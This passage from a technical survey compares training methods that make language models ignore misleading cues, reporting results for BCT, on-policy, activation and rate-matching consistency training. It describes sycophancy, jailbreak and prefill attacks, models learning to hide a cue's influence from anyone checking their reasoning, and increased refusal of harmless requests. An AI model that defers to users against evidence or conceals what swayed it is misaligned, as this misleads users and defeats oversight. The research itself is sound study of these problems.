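Debiasing data of this kind teach a model which parts of a prompt to ignore. To teach it what to respond to, a developer can make counterfactual copies in which a change in content changes the right answer. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) did this for mathematics in *Euston*. Models asked to prove a false theorem often produce a confident proof, because the request implies that the theorem is true. Cheng and colleagues took 3,026 statements from research papers and made a false version of each, changing as little else as possible. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each statement true or false, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise.

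On a balanced test of 200 true and 200 false statements, the untrained model labeled 38.0% of the false statements and 38.5% of the true ones as false, so its verdicts did not distinguish true statements from false ones. After training, it labeled 79.0% of the false statements and 51.5% of the true ones as false. The 27.5-point difference is a real gain in discrimination. On an official benchmark that contains only false statements, accuracy rose by 46.5 points, from 40.4% to 86.9%. Cheng and colleagues warn against taking this larger figure at face value, since calling more statements false raises accuracy on that benchmark whether or not the model has learned any mathematics.

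The trained model rejects about half of all true statements, which makes it a poor filter. But the rise in its rejection rate from 38.5% to 51.5% overstates how much more sceptical it became, because the untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. The reported accuracies imply that the untrained model accepted only 21% of the true statements and left about 40% undecided. It rejected roughly 65% of the true statements it did judge, while the trained model almost always reaches a verdict and rejects 51.5%.

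Reinforcement learning again did better than SFT. SFT on the same pairs improved discrimination by about five points, an approximate figure that Cheng and colleagues reconstructed from run logs. But an earlier reinforcement learning run on a smaller set of pairs cut accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 69.2% to 40.0%. With the full set, accuracy was 65.0%.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) vary both the cue and the evidence. For each question they write two passages of evidence that support opposite positions, then add a claim of authority, at one of three strengths, that always asserts the first position. In half of the pressured prompts the evidence agrees with the authority, and in the other half the model must resist the authority and follow the evidence. An invariant but stubborn model could do well in EIT's tests but would fail on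 that second half.

The reward compares each response with the one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure. A separate language model judges whether the two agree or contradict. Because the reference response changes when the evidence changes, a model cannot earn full reward by repeating one position. For Mistral-7B on factual questions, the score for drift under pressure fell from 0.049 to 0.032, and the score for how much its responses to opposing evidence differ rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Both changes are improvements, which is some evidence that a model can become more resistant to pressure without becoming less responsive to evidence.

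This reward is itself biased. One term subtracts a few points whenever a response agrees with the authority's position, even when the evidence supports that position. Other terms reward the same agreement, so the net effect depends on the weights.

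## Consistency training on the model's own answers

Mohsin and colleagues reward a model for responding under pressure as it did without pressure. *Consistency training* uses only that comparison, training a model to behave on the cued prompt as it does on the clean prompt, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on cued prompts, with the model's own responses to the clean prompts as targets.

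### One question through the procedure

Take the melting-point question again, with platinum as option B and tungsten as option C.

1. The developer gives the model the bare question, asks it to think step by step, and keeps the response. Suppose the model lists the four melting points and concludes that the best answer is (C).
2. The developer draws one of the four options at random, without looking at the response or an answer key. Say the draw gives B.
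3. The developer adds a cue for that option to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is (B)".
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the cued prompt with the response from step 1 as the target. The model practises writing the list of melting points and "(C)" right after reading that the user favours B.
5. The developer mixes in general instructions, answered by the same model, so that it keeps its ability to follow them. In Chua and colleagues' main experiment these made up half of the training set.

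*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines the loss for one question, which for $n$ cued versions of the prompt comes to

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_n), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean prompt, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the cued versions, $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Averaged over the responses $y$ that the original model might give, each term of the sum is a constant plus

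$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)\big).$$

This Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's responses to the cued prompt have the same distribution they had on the clean prompt, which is cue invariance.

When the targets come from an answer key, the best response to a cue depends on how often the training cues are right. In theory, BCT avoids this problem because its target is a sample of the model's own response to the question without the cue. Given the question, the cue carries no further information about that sample, so the optimal behaviour is to ignore the cue, even if every cue in the training set is wrong.

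In practice, drawing the cue at random probably still matters. With four options, a random cue matches the target a quarter of the time. If all cues were wrong and the model answered 78% of clean prompts correctly, the cue would match the target only about 7% of the time, and there would be few examples to stop the model from learning to avoid whichever option the user names. Chua and colleagues draw cues at random because they want the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the cue, not anti-correlated.

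Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many desirable properties of a model are relations between its answers, and that a developer can often check these relations without an outside source of truth. They also warn that a model can satisfy such a relation in useless ways, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. BCT guards against this by training the model to reproduce its original answers. A model that always answered D would be perfectly consistent but have a high loss.

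The original experiment used the answer key in one place, to write its negative training cues. These cues, such as "I don't think the answer is (C)", always named the correct option. The method doesn't require this, since a developer could negate a random option instead.

### When the clean answer is wrong

BCT does not repair errors in the model's original answers. Suppose the model had concluded in step 1 that platinum has the highest melting point. If the random cue names tungsten, the target teaches the model to reject the correct answer. If the cue names platinum, the target teaches it to agree with a mistaken user. If the cue names iron or titanium, the model learns to resist a wrong cue but keep its own wrong answer.

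The training targets are often wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 78% of the clean questions correctly, based on the accuracies that Chua and colleagues list for their training datasets, weighted by dataset size. Roughly a fifth of the targets were therefore wrong. Gupta and colleagues trained smaller models on harder questions, and 239 of their training cues named the correct option. On those questions, the BCT target disagreed with the cue, and so was wrong, 144 times for Gemma-2-2B and 114 times for Llama-3.1-8B. By the support standard, training on these wrong answers is not a mistake, because a bare suggestion gave the model no reason to change its answer.

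BCT can train on questions that the model gets wrong, which Wei and colleagues had to filter out. Its target is the answer the model tends to give without the cue, so the model can produce it from the question alone.

The danger is greater when the clean responses are themselves sycophantic. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They made open models sycophantic by fine-tuning them to confirm users' answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, then applied BCT. Sycophancy rose by 10 percentage points on average and fell in only 7 of 20 runs, though the result was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani point out that these models' clean responses often already contained the bad behaviour, unlike most clean responses from an ordinary model. Averaged over the consistency methods they tried, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama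 models without instruction tuning and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

### Nine cues on GPT-3.5-Turbo

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 cued prompts. Half the targets included written reasoning, and half gave a direct answer. All the cues were suggestions from the user, phrased in 64 ways and placed at varying points in the prompt. The tests used four datasets that were not used in training and added eight other kinds of cue.

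The *biased reasoning rate* is how often the model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue suggests it, minus how often the untrained model gives that answer on the clean prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the suggested wrong answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% without the suggestion, so its rate was 23%. A model that avoided the suggested wrong answers would score below zero.

For "Are you sure?" and for option order, the rate is the share of answers that change. The *self-training control* in the table is a copy of the model fine-tuned on its own responses to clean prompts, with the same instruction data and amount of text as BCT. The last column is the rate after BCT divided by the rate before it.

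| Cue | Untrained | Self-training control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% | 0.14 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% | 0.34 |
| Model's own turn already contains a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% | 0.74 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% | 0.89 |
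| Black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52% | 34% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Example bets invite judging a bet by how it turned out | 34% | 33% | 25% | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option's first letter | 14% | 12% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% | 0.63 |

After training, the model was nearly invariant to the cue it was trained on. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 48.0% before training to 59.0% after, close to the trained model's 59.4% on clean prompts. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by one or two percentage points, about as much as in the control.

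BCT also changed the model's reasoning, not only its final answer. The model's explanations almost never mention the cue, and some are coherent enough to convince a reader. Chua and colleagues read 971 explanations for MMLU exam questions without knowing which model had written them. Coherent arguments for the cued wrong answer made up 27.2% of the untrained model's explanations, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. A human grader who could not solve the problem might have rewarded such arguments, while BCT discourages them without anyone judging whether they are right.

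### How much comes from the cue pairing

The control was trained without cues, but its rate on the suggested-answer cue still fell from 23% to 16%, about a third of BCT's total improvement. The other two thirds, from 16% to 3%, came from pairing cued prompts with clean responses. The split was similar on average for the held-out cues, where the control accounted for 5 of the 16 points of improvement.

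These averages combine results that differ widely by cue. Self-training alone produced 18 of the 31 points of improvement with the black squares. It made the model slightly worse with the wrong argument and did as well as BCT with option order.

It isn't obvious why the control helps, and Chua and colleagues offer no explanation. Training a model on random samples of its own output should, on average, leave its behavior unchanged. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also trained the model to predict the prompts, which may have had some effect.

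The one-third share also doesn't carry over to other models. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the control, it produced two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue in Gemma, but it increased cue following in Llama. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, and a similar baseline changed their sycophancy by less than a point. Without such a control, readers can't tell how much of a BCT study's result is related to cues.

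### Arguments, option order and ignored instructions

The wrong argument was the strongest of the nine cues, and BCT barely weakened it. When the prompt included the argument and a warning that it might be wrong, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 13.5% of questions correctly before BCT and 18.2% after. Chua and colleagues suspect that the other cues anchor the model on an option, while an argument also gives it flawed steps to copy.

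An argument is also the only cue in the set that resembles evidence. If BCT had made the model ignore it, that would not clearly have been an improvement, because the model might have learned to ignore all arguments, including sound ones. Checking for this would require sound arguments for the right answer, which the experiment does not include.

With option order, there is no sentence for the model to learn to disregard and no clean prompt to take a target from, since the options have to come in some order. The training did not help with rewording either. Across ten paraphrases of each question, the spread of the model's answers, measured as entropy, rose from 1.01 bits before training to 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training.

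A further test suggests some overcorrection. In its tasks, the user wants something that goes against the model's habits, such as copying a text with its small mistakes intact. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5% in the control and to 45.0% after BCT. Chua and colleagues suggest that a model trained to ignore misleading remarks from the user also ignores instructions that only look misleading. A general test of instruction following showed no loss, so the damage seems to be limited to unusual requests.

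The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model became stubborn or how it responds to helpful cues. The random draw put some correct suggestions in the training data, but every cue in the tests named a wrong option. "Are you sure?" came only after right answers, so the fall from 50% to 17% shows that the model abandoned fewer right answers. Nobody measured whether it still corrected wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues later found that correct cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones.

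### On-Policy Consistency Training

BCT transfers better when the training cues are worded in many different ways. When Chua and colleagues used a single phrasing instead of the 64 paraphrases, the average reduction on held-out cues fell from 37% to 20%. This suggests that the model had partly learned to ignore particular sentences.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) blame BCT's fixed targets, which are generated once, before training starts. The model is trained to reproduce these targets, and it can lower its loss by memorising their surface form without learning a general habit of disregarding the cue.

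Fixed targets also give the model no practice at recovering from its own bad openings. Suppose that after the user names B, the model tends to begin with "The user thinks it is platinum, so". No clean response contains those words, because the clean prompt contains no user opinion. BCT therefore never trains the model on how to continue from them, although it may well produce them in use.

On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT) has the model write new responses throughout training and corrects those. It uses two copies of the model, a *student* that changes and a *teacher* that stays frozen. The student receives the cued prompt $\tilde{x}$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher writes nothing. It receives the clean prompt $x$ followed by the student's text, and the program reads off how probable each successive token (a word or piece of a word) is under the teacher. For token $y_t$, the training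 signal is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. A positive value means that the student was more inclined to write this token than the teacher, and training makes the token less likely. Summed over a response and averaged over the student's responses, the $\delta_t$ give

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

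BCT minimises the same kind of divergence as OPCT, but with the two distributions in the opposite order. BCT averages over text written by the clean model, while OPCT averages over the student's own text. Both divergences are zero when the cue has no effect on the distribution of the model's answers.

Suppose the response is a single word, and the teacher outputs "tungsten" with probability 0.7 and "platinum" with probability 0.3. The user suggests platinum, and the student outputs "platinum" with probability 0.6 and "tungsten" with probability 0.4. When the student outputs "platinum", the signal is $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$, so training makes that word less likely. When it outputs "tungsten", the signal is $\log(0.4/0.7) = -0.56$, so training makes that word more likely.

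If the student overshoots and says "platinum" only 10% of the time, the signal for that word is $\log(0.1/0.3) = -1.10$, and training makes it more likely again. The objective therefore penalises contrarianism as well as cue following. But if the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, the ideal student is too, because the objective doesn't penalise error itself. Han and colleagues list this as a limitation, since OPCT adds no knowledge and works only if the teacher behaves well on the clean prompt.

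If the student also received the clean prompt, $\delta_t$ would be zero for every token from the start, and the model would learn nothing. OPCT's effect must therefore come from the difference between the two prompts, so unlike BCT, it doesn't need a self-training control.

However, a teacher that has not seen the cue gives a low probability to any mention of it, so as a side effect the student learns not to write that the user suggested B, even when it rejects B. BCT's targets don't mention the cue for the same reason.

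### Results on three model families

Han and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 14,222 cued prompts (somewhat fewer for one BCT run) and tested them on 6,000 prompts built from different questions. The "suggested answer given" column in the table counts every time the model gave the wrong answer the user had suggested. The biased reasoning rate subtracts how often the model gave that same answer without the suggestion.

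| Model | Training | Biased reasoning rate | Suggested answer given | Same answer with and without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 10.3% | 16.5% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 6.6% | 12.9% | 84.6% |
| | OPCT | 2.5% | 8.6% | 89.5% |
| Nemotron-30B | none | 13.3% | 18.8% | 78.4% |
| | BCT | 6.6% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| | OPCT | 3.5% | 8.9% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | none | 5.6% | 10.9% | 86.2% |
| | BCT | 3.3% | 8.7% | 87.6% |
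| | OPCT | 1.2% | 6.7% | 90.3% |

OPCT roughly halved how often the models gave the suggested wrong answer, from an average of 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. The halving understates how much OPCT reduced the cue's influence, because the models choose those same answers 5% to 6% of the time without a cue. The biased reasoning rate fell by 74% to 79% under OPCT and by 36% to 50% under BCT. Accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed.

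Even after OPCT, 10.5% of Qwen's answers differ between the clean and cued prompts, although the net shift towards the suggested option is only 2.5 points. Under BCT, the net shift shrank by more than a third, but almost as many answers changed as before. Some of the remaining changes are probably chance effects of a slightly different prompt and some may be moves away from the user's suggestion, but these figures don't distinguish between them.

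The comparison with BCT is also somewhat uneven. For Qwen and Nemotron, BCT used 4,998 clean responses, one per question, and reused each one for all the cues for that question. OPCT drew four new responses for every cued prompt, about 57,000 in all, so some of its advantage could come from the greater variety of text. OPCT also took longer to train, about 48 hours for the three models compared with two and a half for BCT.

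The clearest difference in capabilities is in gpt-oss-20b. After sycophancy training with BCT, it lost 15 to 35 points on three benchmarks covering graduate-level science, instruction following and mathematics, but with OPCT it stayed within about seven points of its original scores.

The fixed targets may not be the only cause. Some of the first targets for this model were cut off before reaching an answer, and training on them taught it to skip its reasoning and made it collapse. Han and colleagues removed those examples, but the collapse shows how sensitive the model is to the format of its training text. They also describe the BCT data as containing only cued pairs, without the general instructions that made up half of Chua and colleagues' set. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* found no loss of exam accuracy when it applied BCT with fresh targets to Gemma and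 Gemini models, so BCT need not lower accuracy.

OPCT does not always preserve capabilities either. When Han and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B to refuse disguised harmful requests, the model's score on the mathematics benchmark fell from 80.8% to 59.2%, about the same drop as with BCT.

Every cue in the sycophancy experiment, in both training and testing, was meant to point to a wrong answer, so Han and colleagues did not measure how the models treat correct suggestions or whether they still respond to real evidence. Some of the cues claim expertise. In one test prompt about lung cancer, the user reports that "a leading expert" chose saturated fat. The BCT model recalls a clinical trial that points to the right answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but still defers to the expert. The OPCT model cites the trial and answers correctly. That is the better response here, but the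 teacher's prompts never include a claim of expertise, so the student learns to give such claims no weight, even when the expert is reliable.

If a developer added evidence, such as the table of melting points, only to the student's prompt, OPCT would likewise train the student to answer as if the evidence were not there, and BCT would do the same with its fixed targets. To prevent this, the developer could put the table in both prompts and the user's guess only in the student's. Neither experiment includes such pairs.

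## Consistency training on activations, attention and answer rates

BCT and OPCT compare the text a model writes with and without the cue. A developer can instead compare the computation that produces the text, or only the final answers.

These models are *transformers*, networks that pass a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer has two main parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The numbers the network computes for a prompt are its *activations*. Information flows only forwards through the text, so a cue can change the activations at later tokens but not at earlier ones.

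### Activation consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* first tests whether matching activations would help. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, a clean exam question and recorded its activations at every layer and token. They then gave it the same question with a suggested wrong answer and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called *activation patching*. They patched only the prompt, and the model wrote its reply normally. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure to only 65%.

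The 86% is about as high as this score can go. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of clean questions correctly on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it picks any particular one 13% of the time without a cue, so a cue-invariant model would avoid the suggested answer about 87% of the time. A score this close to the limit is expected, because overwriting every activation in the prompt practically turns the cued prompt back into the clean one. The test shows what perfect matching would achieve, but not whether training can produce it.

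*Activation consistency training* (ACT) tries to make the model produce the patched state by itself. Its loss is the average squared distance

$$\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta}^{l,t}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0}^{l,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $h^{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the cued prompt and $x$ the clean one. The model in training is $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ is the same model before training, whose activations serve as fixed targets. If the stream held only two numbers, $(0.8, -0.2)$ on the clean prompt and $(0.5, 0.2)$ on the cued one, the loss at that position would be $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$. ACT uses no responses at all, so the model never practises writing an answer.

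The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share. If the user writes "I believe the answer is B" and then asks the melting-point question, the shared ending is the whole question. Training went wrong when the researchers tried to match every position. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so it is unclear what they should match.

This makes ACT sensitive to the cue's position. If the user asks the question first and adds the guess afterwards, the shared ending is only the few markers that close the user's turn, so ACT has almost nothing to train on. Gupta and colleagues, who put every training cue before the question, found that ACT did little against cues at the end of the prompt. The model can also still attend to the cue's tokens while it writes its reply, because ACT does not train on those tokens.

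Like BCT, ACT copies any flaws in the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. When Africa and Mani applied ACT to models they had already made sycophantic, sycophancy rose by a statistically significant amount. It also rose under BCT, but that increase was not statistically significant.

### Results up to Gemini 2.5 Flash

The researchers compared ACT and BCT on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model at the time, with its reasoning mode off. In the training prompts, the user preferred a wrong answer. One of the two other baselines was supervised fine-tuning on *stale* targets, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues' experiment. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred response was the model's reply to the clean prompt, and the other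 was its reply to the cued prompt.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on the clean questions. The margin of error is about one point.

| Model | Untrained | Stale targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
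| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT did about equally well on the Gemma models. Both fell well short of what seemed possible from the patching results. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT gained 15 points, while patching had gained 37. If we again assume that errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the two methods removed between a third and just over half of the suggestion's effect on the Gemma models. On Gemini, BCT removed about a third. ACT's gain there was within the margin of error, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

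Stale targets can fail in two ways. They may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or they may come from a weaker model and make the new one less capable. The second problem is the obvious candidate to explain Gemini's 24-point drop in accuracy. Gemini's avoidance score also fell, probably because the model made more errors overall rather than because it became more sycophantic. A model that is right only 66% of the time picks any particular wrong option about 11% of the time by chance, compared with 3% for the untrained Gemini. That difference is larger than the entire drop in the avoidance score.

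The age gap may matter a lot. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the stale targets came from the preceding generation of models, and MMLU accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with fresh targets. Fresh targets are generated with the model's starting weights just before training, so they are still the fixed targets that Han and colleagues object to.

DPO gave the best avoidance score on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini, which chose the suggested wrong answer 27% of the time after training, up from 14%. Gemini's accuracy on clean prompts hardly changed, so this looks like a real increase in sycophancy. The researchers don't explain it. Gemini's replies to the clean and cued prompts usually agreed already, so many training pairs may have contrasted two versions of the same answer. That could explain why DPO didn't help, but not why the rate nearly doubled.

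Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. On one benchmark, BCT cut the jailbreak success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. However, BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests.

BCT and ACT seem to reach similar sycophancy scores in different ways. During BCT on Gemma 3 4B, the model was learning to write the same responses to clean and cued prompts, but the distance between its activations on the two prompts grew. So a model can stop following a cue even while the cue's effect on its activations increases. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely lowered BCT's loss.

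### Attention patterns and MLP units

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, try imposing consistency at two places in the transformer other than the residual stream.

*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches where the model looks. At each token, every attention head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the current and earlier tokens. On the clean melting-point question, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "tungsten", and the user's guess might pull that weight towards "platinum". AttCT penalises the difference between the two patterns, averaged over layers $l$, heads $k$ and the tokens $t$ that the prompts share:

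$$\mathbb{E}_{l,k,t}\Big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{l,k}_t(x)\,\|\,A^{l,k}_t(\tilde{x})\big)\Big].$$

$A$ is the set of attention weights, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions are from their average. The JSD stays finite even where one distribution gives a token zero weight, and training was smoother with it than with the six alternatives Gautam and colleagues tried.

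*MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) matches the hidden units inside each MLP, which are roughly the features the layer has detected at that token. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{l,t}\big[1 - \cos\big(m^{l,t}(\tilde{x}),\, m^{l,t}(x)\big)\big],$$

where $m$ is the list of hidden-unit values. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size. Training leaves the MLPs themselves frozen and adjusts only the attention weights, so the model has to learn to send the MLPs the same information with and without the cue.

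Gautam and colleagues trained five models of 4 to 27 billion parameters with each method. The two middle columns give the biased reasoning rate after training as a fraction of the rate before training, averaged over the models. The last column shows how often the models agreed with a user's stated views, many of which were political or philosophical. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Method | What it matches | Held-out questions | MMLU questions | Agreement with user's views |
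|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| BCT | response text | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| ACT | residual stream | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| AttCT | attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% |
| MLPCT | MLP hidden units | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |

On exam questions, the three internal methods removed most of the suggestion's effect, and clean accuracy hardly changed. They reduced agreement with users' opinions much less. ACT removed about a quarter of the agreement above 50%, and AttCT and MLPCT each removed about a sixth.

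The comparison probably underrates BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT left the biased reasoning rate on MMLU unchanged at 52%, while ACT cut it to almost zero. In the earlier experiment on the same model, the two methods worked equally well, and neither came close to removing the effect. The learning rate was tuned separately for each method in that experiment, which might explain why BCT did better there. It is less clear why ACT did so much better this time.

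ACT, AttCT and MLPCT appear to change the model in much the same way. Gautam and colleagues measured the average shift each method caused in Gemma 3 4B's activations. Midway through the network, the three shifts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.75 to 0.79. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at that depth and partly opposed to it in a later layer. Copying the residual stream at a single layer and token from the ACT model into the original model corrected 78% of the errors that ACT had fixed.

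Internal matching needs a clean counterpart for the tokens it compares, which some prompts lack. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". The clean and attacked versions are identical before those words, so the losses on the prompt are zero from the start and training on them doesn't change the model. BCT compares what comes after those words, and it eliminated the attack's effect on both models tested.

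Repeated objections cause a similar problem. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns without giving reasons. By the last turn, a judge model rated 62% of the replies to ordinary chat requests as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so the rejections have no counterpart in it to match. "Are you sure?" would also have no counterpart, which suggests that internal matching would be a poor defence against it, though this experiment measured distress, not changed answers. However, BCT made the model follow misleading arguments for wrong options 14 points more often.

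### Matching the rate of the cued answer

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* takes the opposite approach and constrains the model as little as possible. In *rate-matching consistency training* (RMCT), the model answers the clean and cued prompts many times each, and a program counts how often the answer suggested by the cue appears in each set. Reinforcement learning then pulls the rate on the cued prompt towards the rate on the clean one, and nothing else about a response affects its reward.

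Let $p$ be the share of responses to the clean prompt that give the cued answer, and $\tilde{p}$ the share for the cued prompt. Let $T_i$ be 1 if response $i$ to the cued prompt gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for that response is

$$r_i = -(\tilde{p} - p)(T_i - \tilde{p}).$$

Suppose the user suggests platinum, and the model answers platinum in 40% of its responses to the cued prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. The gap is 0.35. A platinum response earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response earns $-0.35 \times (-0.4) = +0.14$, so platinum becomes less likely. If training overshoots and the cued rate drops to 2%, the gap is −0.03 and the signs flip, so a platinum response now earns about +0.03. RMCT therefore discourages both cue following and contrarianism.

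The formula comes from minimizing the squared gap $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{p}-p)^2$. The factor $\tilde{p}-p$ gives the direction the rate should move, and $T_i - \tilde{p}$ gives the direction each response moves it. The program needs many samples to estimate both rates, so the researchers drew 128 responses per prompt.

The target can move because the basic reward doesn't fix the clean rate. The researchers describe an optional anchor that ties the rate to its starting value, but they left it out as unnecessary. They had picked the cued option at random from the wrong answers, so the model had no way to avoid that particular option on the clean prompt. However, the model can still develop a general preference for one letter. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with RMCT, it came to answer D on 54% of clean questions. A model with such a preference resists many cues simply because it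 would answer D with or without them.

RMCT also doesn't need a clean prompt. A developer could show the model the same options in several orders and train it to pick tungsten, in each order, at closer to the average rate across all of them. This would suit option-order bias, where BCT has no clean version to copy, but the researchers did not test it.

### Whether models still mention the cue

The main reason for leaving the rest of the response free is that training a model to match whole responses can teach it to hide a cue's influence. BCT's targets never mention the cue, so they train the model both to give the clean answer and to write as if the user had suggested nothing. The model may still write this way when it fails to resist the cue. Someone checking its reasoning for undue influence would then find no sign that it had followed the cue.

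To test this, the RMCT researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option. They tested the models with six kinds of cue on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They then counted how many responses contained anything that would make no sense without the cue, using only the questions on which the cue had switched the answer to the cued option.

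After BCT, both models mentioned the trained cue much less often, and also mentioned the five held-out cues much less often on average. Control models trained only on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before. After RMCT, neither model mentioned any held-out cue significantly less often, and gpt-oss-20b mentioned those cues more often on average. However, gpt-oss-20b did mention the trained cue less often after RMCT. A reward against following an argument also discourages discussing it if most responses that discuss the argument also follow it.

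The count covers different questions before and after training. If BCT mainly fixes the cases in which the model openly defers to the cue, the model will mention the cue less often in the cases that remain, even if its habits have not changed. This could explain part of the result for Llama. It is a weaker explanation for gpt-oss-20b, which mentioned the held-out cues much less after BCT even though BCT did not significantly reduce how often they switched its answers.

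RMCT was otherwise competitive with BCT. BCT reduced following of the trained cue more, but on the held-out cues RMCT did equally well for Llama and better for gpt-oss-20b. BCT made gpt-oss-20b more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted in its own earlier turn. The questions are so hard that no model got more than a quarter of them right, so many of the switches were from one wrong answer to another. Some switches also happened by chance. A model that guessed evenly among five options would switch to the cued one on 16% of questions ($0.8 \times 0.2$) with no influence from the cue. But it would switch away from the cued option equally often, and such switches were comparatively rare.

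As in Chua and colleagues' experiment, every argument supported a wrong option, so the tests could not show whether the models would still accept a sound argument.

RMCT learned from only 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 examples before it had a significant effect. But RMCT used 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in all, compared with 4,096 training examples for BCT, half of them general instructions.

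## What consistency training does to correct cues

The papers that introduced BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT tested them only on cues that name a wrong answer, so they don't show what happens when the user is right. To find out, Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each of the four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt opened with a user's suggestion, which was correct 20% of the time, and the models replied with a single letter.

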